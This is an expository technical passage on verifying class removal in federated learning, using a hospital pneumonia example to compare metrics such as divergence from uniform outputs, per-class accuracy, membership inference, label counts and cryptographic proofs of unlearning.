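The case for looking at features is strongest when the new model will reach people who never had the old one, such as a hospital that joins later or the buyer of a diagnostic product. Current clients may still have the original model, which recognises pneumonia without any relearning. An outsider needs some labelled pneumonia X-rays to run a probe or an ordinary relearning test, so leftover features mainly help them build a better detector from fewer images.

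If the hospitals had no right to use the pneumonia X-rays, the relative form of the view is the right standard, because even a head start in relearning the class is a benefit from those X-rays. Quick relearning helps the hospital with the unreliable heart-attack labels, since it will want the model to make that diagnosis again once the labels are corrected.

In face recognition, features can matter more than scores, because systems like that of Aggarwal and colleagues compare features directly. But the absolute form of the view makes little sense there. A good face recogniser can match two photographs of a person who was never in its training data, so one that failed to do this only for the removed person would single that person out.

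Making the features reveal less about the removed class than the retrained model's do also seems to reduce accuracy on the remaining classes. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, UNSIR achieved this, but its accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-10 classes was only 23.3%. When they ran Boundary Unlearning for 20 passes instead of one, its excess over the retrained model on the CIFAR-10 probe fell from 4.4 points to 0.6, but accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 79.2% to 21.8%. On the COVID-19 X-rays, the longer training lowered accuracy by 21 points and didn't reduce the excess.

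These methods may be crude, so the results don't prove that deeper erasure has to be this destructive. But there is reason to expect some harm. A model retrained on tuberculosis and fractures learns to detect shadows in the lungs to recognise tuberculosis, and the same features help a probe find pneumonia. To hide pneumonia from the probe altogether, the hospitals would have to weaken features that the model uses to recognise tuberculosis.

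## How the target is checked in a federation

Probes and relearning tests examine a model's features, but most researchers who remove a class from a federated model rely on simpler checks of its answers. These checks don't all test the same view of success:

| Check | What it measures | View it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the removed and remaining classes | How often the model gives each group its correct label | The class is never predicted |
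| Divergence from a uniform distribution | How undecided the model is about each input | Random choice, if that means uniform outputs |
| Accuracy on each class, compared with a retrained model's | Whether the model recognises each remaining class as well as it should | The class is never predicted, in finer detail |
| Membership inference | Whether training examples get different answers from unseen ones | Answers like a retrained model's, but only in part |
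| Counts of the labels given to removed-class images | Where those images go | Random choice or answers like a retrained model's, depending on the comparison |

### The survey's metrics

Romandini and colleagues list 15 ways to check that a model has forgotten something and mark the kinds of request each suits best. They mark only two for removing a class. One is accuracy on test images of the removed class, which should be as low as possible. The other compares the model's accuracy on each class with a retrained model's. They mark membership attacks only for removing clients and single examples, although their review notes that Wang and colleagues used one after removing a class.

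Neither of the two class checks shows which labels the removed images receive. The table of metrics in the survey by Jeong and colleagues covers accuracy, loss, distances between models and attacks, but it has no count of labels either. They also point out that the field has no common benchmark, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

Some of the checks that Romandini and colleagues list compare the models' weights. Wei and colleagues found a serious problem with this approach. They trained a CIFAR-10 model with ten clients, then retrained it several times without one of them. The distance from the first retrained model's weights was 141.757 to the original model's and 141.913 to the second retrained model's, so by this measure the original matches a retrained model as well as another retrained model does.

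Distances between weights may be more useful when the models start from the same random weights. Chen and Shu report distances of only about 0.2 to 0.5 between their retrained models and the models produced by methods that preserved accuracy, which suggests that their models shared a starting point.

### Distance from a uniform output

One of the survey's metrics seems made for the random-choice ideal. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output and a uniform distribution:

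divergence = ln L − H

Here H is the entropy of the output and L is the total number of classes, including the removed one. A model with ten classes therefore scores 0 only if it gives every class a probability of 10%, the removed class among them. If it chooses at random among the nine remaining classes, as the survey recommends, it scores ln 10 − ln 9 = 0.105. The table compares three possible outputs for truck images after the removal of trucks:

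| Output | Truck | Each other class | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the nine remaining classes | 0% | 11.1% | 0.105 |
| Uniform over all ten classes | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Still favours trucks | 20% | 8.9% | 0.044 |

The model in the last row labels every truck correctly, yet it scores better than the model that meets the survey's ideal. The penalty for leaving out the removed class is larger when there are fewer classes. It is 0.405 for the hospitals' three-label model and 0.010 for a model with 100 labels.

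A federation could correct this by dropping the removed class's probability, rescaling the others and comparing the result with a uniform distribution over the remaining classes. The first model would then score 0, but the third would too, so the federation would also have to check accuracy on the removed class.

Romandini and colleagues take the metric from VeriFi, a system that lets a departing client check whether the shared model has forgotten its data, and they don't recommend it for classes. In their own experiment with a departing client, they compared the model's divergence with that of a model retrained without the client. This is a better way to use the metric than the rule in their table, where lower values count as better. A retrained model usually recognises many of the departed client's images, since other clients hold similar ones, so its divergence should be well above zero.

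If the aim is to match a retrained model, near-zero divergence from a uniform prediction may not be the right target for a removed class. Suppose a ten-class model retrained without automobiles gives a typical automobile image a 99% probability of being a truck. Its divergence is about 2.2, close to the maximum of 2.3. An unlearned model with a divergence near zero would behave very differently from the retrained model.

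The formula also does not specify whether to average the outputs before or after computing the divergence. A model that assigns each truck image to one of the nine remaining classes with complete confidence, and spreads the images evenly across those classes, has a divergence of 2.303 for every image. If the federation averages the outputs first, the result is 0.105, the same as for a model that is undecided among the nine classes on every image. To find out whether individual outputs are uniform, the federation has to compute the divergence for each image and then average.

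### Accuracy on each class

Romandini and colleagues suggest using a comparison from Wang and colleagues' pruning experiments to check that a model spreads the removed images over the remaining classes. Wang and colleagues removed one or two classes from CIFAR-10, then compared the pruned model's accuracy on each class with a retrained model's. The accuracies differed by at most 0.59%, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of accuracies was at most 5.27 × 10⁻⁶.

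This comparison can't detect how a model spreads the removed images. Suppose the hospitals test two unlearned models on 100 X-rays of each kind:

| X-rays | Model A: tuberculosis / fracture | Model B: tuberculosis / fracture |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tuberculosis | 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 |
| 100 fracture | 8 / 92 | 8 / 92 |
| 100 pneumonia | 100 / 0 | 50 / 50 |

Model A labels every pneumonia X-ray as tuberculosis, which is what the survey warns against, while Model B splits them evenly between tuberculosis and fractures. Both models are 90% accurate on tuberculosis, 92% on fractures and 0% on pneumonia, so the divergence between their accuracies is zero. The accuracy on a class depends only on that class's images, so the pneumonia X-rays can't affect the figures for tuberculosis or fractures, and the accuracy on pneumonia is zero whichever wrong labels they get.

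The hospitals could notice the difference by measuring precision, the share of a model's diagnoses that are correct. Of Model A's 198 tuberculosis diagnoses, 90 (45%) are correct, compared with about 61% of Model B's 148. But precision also depends on how many pneumonia X-rays the test set contains, and it doesn't separate their effect from that of the mistakes on fractures.

Per-class accuracy is still useful for finding damage to the remaining classes. If a removal lowers accuracy on one of nine remaining classes by 18 points and leaves the others unchanged, the average falls by only two points. Someone who sees only the average might miss that the model has become much worse at one diagnosis.

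The tiny divergence that Wang and colleagues report is weaker evidence than it looks. Divergence compares each class's share of the total accuracy, and for small differences it grows with the square of the difference. If each class's share differs by 0.3% of its value, the divergence is about half of 0.003², or 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. The divergence would also be zero if accuracy fell by half on every class, because the shares would stay the same. Wang and colleagues also report the accuracy differences, which have neither problem.

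One definition of unlearning requires the model to produce the same output distribution as a model trained without the class. Per-class accuracy is a much weaker test because it ignores the model's probabilities and, when the model is wrong, which label it predicted.

### Membership inference

Wang and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack on images of the removed class. Its success rates against the pruned and retrained models differed by at most 0.63%. They take this to mean that pruning leaves no more information about the class than retraining does.

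But they report only the differences between success rates, not the rates. An attack that did no better than guessing against either model would give the same result. Running the attack against the original model would have shown whether it could detect training images.

Some membership attacks are almost bound to fail after a class removal. Romandini and colleagues describe one in which the attacker guesses that an example was in the training data if its loss is lower than the model's average training loss. Suppose that average is 0.2, and the unlearned model gives every pneumonia X-ray a 0.1% probability of pneumonia. The loss on each one is −ln(0.001) ≈ 6.9, so the attacker concludes that none of them was in the training data, as they would if the class had simply been masked.

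The survey's "forgetting rate" scores the results of such an attack by multiplying the share of removed examples that the attack recognised before the removal by the share that it doesn't recognise afterwards. If the attack recognised 150 of the 180 pneumonia X-rays before and 9 after, the forgetting rate is (150/180) × (171/180) = 0.79. A perfect removal could score at most 0.83, because the attack missed 30 of the X-rays before the removal. A low rate may therefore be due to a weak attack rather than a poor removal.

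Stronger attacks adjust for how difficult each example is. An easy X-ray might get 95% confidence from any good model, while a difficult one gets 90% from models trained on it and 40% from others. A single cut-off of 92% would flag the easy X-ray as training data even if the model had never seen it, and miss the difficult one even if the model had trained on it. Chen and Shu use a likelihood-ratio attack, which estimates two ranges of confidence for each example, one from models trained on it and one from models trained without it, and checks which range fits the unlearned model better.

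A simpler attack with no such adjustment stayed near chance, while the stronger one detected signs of a removed client in the blood-cell federation. The ideal score is 0.5. FedRecovery, which subtracts stored traces of the client's updates, scored 0.572, and FedDNI, which adds noise, scored 0.546. FedCARE scored 0.461 and FedQUIT 0.455. On the three other image collections tested, every method scored within about 0.02 of 0.5.

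Chen and Shu conclude that FedCARE and FedQUIT match retraining. That seems too generous, because an attacker who knows that an attack tends to be wrong can reverse its guesses. FedQUIT's score of 0.455 then becomes 0.545, practically the same as FedDNI's.

These tests check individual examples. When a federation removes a whole class, an outsider may only want to know whether that class was ever in the training data, which is what CMIA tries to determine.

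### Counting the labels

A federation can find out where the removed images go by running them through the model and counting the labels. Here are invented results for 1,000 test images of trucks, which neither the unlearned nor the retrained model can label correctly:

| Label | Unlearned model | Retrained model | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 700 | 680 | 111.1 |
| Ship | 100 | 120 | 111.1 |
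| Aeroplane | 50 | 70 | 111.1 |
| Horse | 50 | 40 | 111.1 |
| Cat | 40 | 30 | 111.1 |
| Dog | 20 | 20 | 111.1 |
| Bird | 20 | 20 | 111.1 |
| Deer | 10 | 10 | 111.1 |
| Frog | 10 | 10 | 111.1 |

The federation can test for an even spread by computing the entropy of the unlearned model's counts, treated as shares of 1,000. The entropy is 1.16, compared with a maximum of ln 9 = 2.20. An even spread over three labels would have about the same entropy, so the model's predictions fall mostly on far fewer than nine labels.

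Total variation is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

total variation = ½ × (|0.700 − 0.111| + |0.100 − 0.111| + … + |0.010 − 0.111|) = 0.59

This means 59% of the trucks would need a different label for the spread to be even. A model that picked labels at random would still score about 0.04, because its counts would vary a little by chance.

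A chi-square test shows whether chance could explain the difference. For each label, the federation squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count:

χ² = (700 − 111.1)²/111.1 + (100 − 111.1)²/111.1 + … + (10 − 111.1)²/111.1 ≈ 3,568

The test has eight degrees of freedom because the nine counts must total 1,000, so any eight of them determine the ninth. A model that chose at random would score about 8 on average and exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time, so a score of 3,568 rules out an even spread.

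However, chi-square is a poor measure of the size of the difference because it grows with the number of images. For example, 100 trucks split in the same shares would give a chi-square of 357. The test also assumes that the images are independent, which several X-rays of one patient are not. Chi-square is best used to rule out chance, and total variation to measure the size of the difference.

The total variation distance between these counts and the retrained model's is only 0.04, so the unlearned model comes close to matching the retrained model even though it fails the test for an even spread. A model with an even spread would be at a distance of 0.58 from the retrained one. To judge whether 0.04 is small enough, the federation would need to know how much retrained models differ from one another.

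Two models can produce similar counts but label individual images differently. The unlearned model classifies 700 trucks as automobiles and the retrained model classifies 680 that way, but as few as 380 images might be in both groups. If the federation has both models, it should also count the images that they label the same way.

It should also measure how confident the answers are, because label counts can be even when individual outputs are not uniform. It can drop the removed label, rescale the other probabilities, compute the entropy of the output for each image, and average the results. The closer the average is to 2.20, the closer the outputs are to uniform.

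Suppose the average is 1.5 for the unlearned model in the table and 0.4 for the retrained one. Both models assign trucks to mostly the same classes, but the unlearned model does so with far less confidence. Neither label counts nor accuracy would show this difference.

### Who can run the check

The server has the model but no X-rays, so the clients that hold pneumonia X-rays have to do the counting. Romandini and colleagues make a similar point about client removal, where only the client can test the model on its own private data. For pneumonia, the check would work as follows:

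1. The server sends the final model to North and East.
2. Each hospital runs its pneumonia test X-rays through the model. North gets 24 tuberculosis labels and 6 fracture labels, and East gets 9 and 6.
3. The hospitals agree on a secret random number for each label, which North adds to its count and East subtracts. If the number for tuberculosis is 57, North sends 81 and East sends −48.
4. The server adds the two numbers and gets 33 tuberculosis labels. In the same way, it gets 12 fracture labels.

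The hospitals can add up their entropies in the same way, and the server then divides by the total number of X-rays, 45. They should also combine counts when they measure accuracy. If the model correctly labels one hospital's only pneumonia X-ray and mislabels all 119 of another's, the average of the two accuracies is 50%, but the model labelled only 1 of the 120 X-rays correctly.

The random numbers hide each hospital's counts from the server but not from the other hospital. If North learns the total and knows that only two hospitals hold pneumonia X-rays, it can subtract its own counts to get East's. If East has only one test X-ray, North then knows how the model labelled that patient's X-ray. The hospitals could withhold small totals or add random noise. Noise of two or three either way could change the result with 45 images, though it would hardly matter with 1,000.

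A hospital could also report false counts. Jeong and colleagues note that, when a client leaves, only that client can confirm that the model has forgotten its data. A class held by several hospitals is a little easier to check, because very different results from North and East would justify investigating. They wouldn't prove dishonesty, since the hospitals may have different patients or scanners. When one hospital holds the whole class, as West does with tuberculosis, no other hospital can repeat the test with its own X-rays.

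In *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) suggest that independent auditors could also help with the checking. They warn that testing can create new risks, because a dishonest auditor or client could use a membership attack to learn about other people's data. Label counts reveal less than the model's outputs for individual patients, so the hospitals should share only totals where possible.

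### When the test data has to go too

A deletion request may cover the images needed for the check. If the hospitals had no right to hold the pneumonia X-rays, they will probably have to delete both the training and test images. If the request allows a short delay, they could keep both sets out of the recovery rounds, run the check on the final model, and then delete them. Nguyen and colleagues note that the GDPR generally gives an organisation one month to respond to a request, or up to three in complex cases.

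The model is worth checking on the training images before they are deleted, because it can memorise replacement labels for those images and still classify new ones differently. If the counts for the training and test images differ clearly, the test results alone would be misleading.

After deletion, the hospitals could test the model on public pneumonia X-rays or on X-rays from new patients who consent. Public images may come from different scanners, and that difference alone could change the labels the model assigns. A person removed from a face-recognition system could supply new photographs of herself or run the check on her own device.

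The hospital with the unreliable heart-attack codes still has the records, but it doesn't know which of them describe heart attacks. If it used the old codes to choose the test cases, the test would mix patients who had heart attacks with patients who didn't. A cardiologist would first need to review a sample of the records.

### Working without a retrained model

The hospitals can test for an even spread without retraining, because they know the expected counts in advance. To test whether the model behaves like a retrained one, they need a substitute for the retrained model, which is impractical to train.

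The federation's members could prepare a reference for comparison before any removal request arrives. When they first train the shared model, they could also train a few smaller models, each without one class, then record how often each model assigns each label to examples of its missing class and the average entropy of those predictions. This would take a lot of computation, but they would need to do it only once. The results would show how strongly models that never saw a class favour particular labels for it, and how much those models vary.

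One reference model per class may not be enough. Wei and colleagues tested three retrained models on a departed client's images and got similar accuracies of 79.06%, 80.28% and 80.49%, but the probability they gave the correct label varied considerably between models for some images. They conclude that a single retrained model is an unreliable standard for individual examples. Totals over many images should be steadier, which is another reason to compare counts.

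A less demanding option is to test the unlearned model on diseases absent from every hospital's training data. If it usually gives 65% of the X-rays of an unknown disease the same label, with an average entropy of 0.3, its predictions for pneumonia should probably be broadly similar. If its predictions for pneumonia are almost uniform, the model still distinguishes pneumonia from unknown diseases. This comparison doesn't show which label pneumonia should get, and a disease that looks like nothing else in the data may be a poor guide if pneumonia resembles other diseases there.

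The original model with the pneumonia label masked can give a rough idea of the most likely labels. But it shouldn't be the standard, because a federation that only masked the label would then get a perfect score.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest setting thresholds in advance, such as a drop of more than 90% in performance on the removed data. This is hard to apply to a class. One of the CIFAR-100 models that Wang and colleagues pruned labelled only 54% of the removed class correctly before pruning, so its accuracy couldn't fall by 90 percentage points. If the threshold instead means a drop of 90% of the original accuracy, that model could pass while still labelling about 5% of the class correctly, whereas a model retrained without the class would score zero.

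Another of their measures is the distance between the unlearned and retrained models' outputs or weights on the remaining data. The hospitals would also need to measure it on pneumonia X-rays.

They also suggest checking that accuracy on each remaining client's test set changes by no more than about 0.5%. This makes sense when a client leaves, but removing a class should lower accuracy on any test set that contains that class. If 60% of North's test X-rays show pneumonia and the original model labels 90% of each kind correctly, a perfect removal lowers North's accuracy from 90% to 36%. The hospitals should leave out the pneumonia X-rays before applying this test.

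The hospitals should agree on which substitute to use before the removal. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, warns that without a common definition of forgetting, a service provider can select the checks that make its model look best. A provider could easily do this with a masked model by reporting accuracy and the results of a loss-based membership attack but leaving out label counts.

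### Proof that the removal took place

Much of the recent research on verification is instead about whether the server and clients carried out the agreed procedure. Nguyen and colleagues call this correctness and distinguish it from completeness, which means that the data no longer influences the model. A proof that a client ran five passes of gradient ascent would be as valid for Chen and Shu's ruined blood-cell model as for a successful removal.

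The strongest methods use cryptography. With a zero-knowledge proof, a hospital can convince others that it computed an update correctly without revealing its X-rays. Nguyen and colleagues also describe proofs that the server has subtracted a departed client's update from the total. They warn that such proofs take a lot of computation and become impractical for very large models. Secure hardware is faster and can confirm that the right program was loaded, but not that it ran to the end without interference. A shared ledger can permanently record who did what, but it can't prove that each step was correct.

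*Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) uses cryptography to let devices check, without the original examples, that the server has carried out an unlearning request. It covers networks in which a drone helps to run the server. The system uses hashes, which are short fingerprints of the updates, that can be combined in the same way as the updates themselves, so the devices can check a calculation on encrypted updates.

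Such a system is most useful when the unwanted contribution is separate from the rest, as a departing client's updates are. North's updates combine what it learned from pneumonia and fractures, so there is no recorded pneumonia update to subtract. A proof could instead show that North and East ran the agreed erasing step and then trained on data with no pneumonia labels. But the proof would still be valid if East had secretly relabelled its pneumonia X-rays as fractures.

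Other systems let clients test the model themselves. *PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, 2026) uses fingerprints that participants can check without a central authority. Romandini and colleagues describe VeriFi, in which a departing client chooses examples called markers, trains its local model on them, and later checks whether the shared model has forgotten them. The markers can be examples on which the model's loss is unusually high or varies most from round to round. According to Ng and colleagues, the client can test over several rounds without learning anything about other clients.

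Markers are less informative when a whole class is removed. Once the model stops predicting pneumonia, it gets every pneumonia X-ray wrong, whether or not the X-ray was a marker. North could plant an artificial trigger instead, but *Forgetting to Witness* (2026) points out that users would have to prepare their own trigger data and that the result depends on which examples they choose. Jeong and colleagues note that simple triggers also tend to fade during ordinary training, so if North's trigger stopped working, the hospitals still wouldn't know whether the model had forgotten pneumonia.
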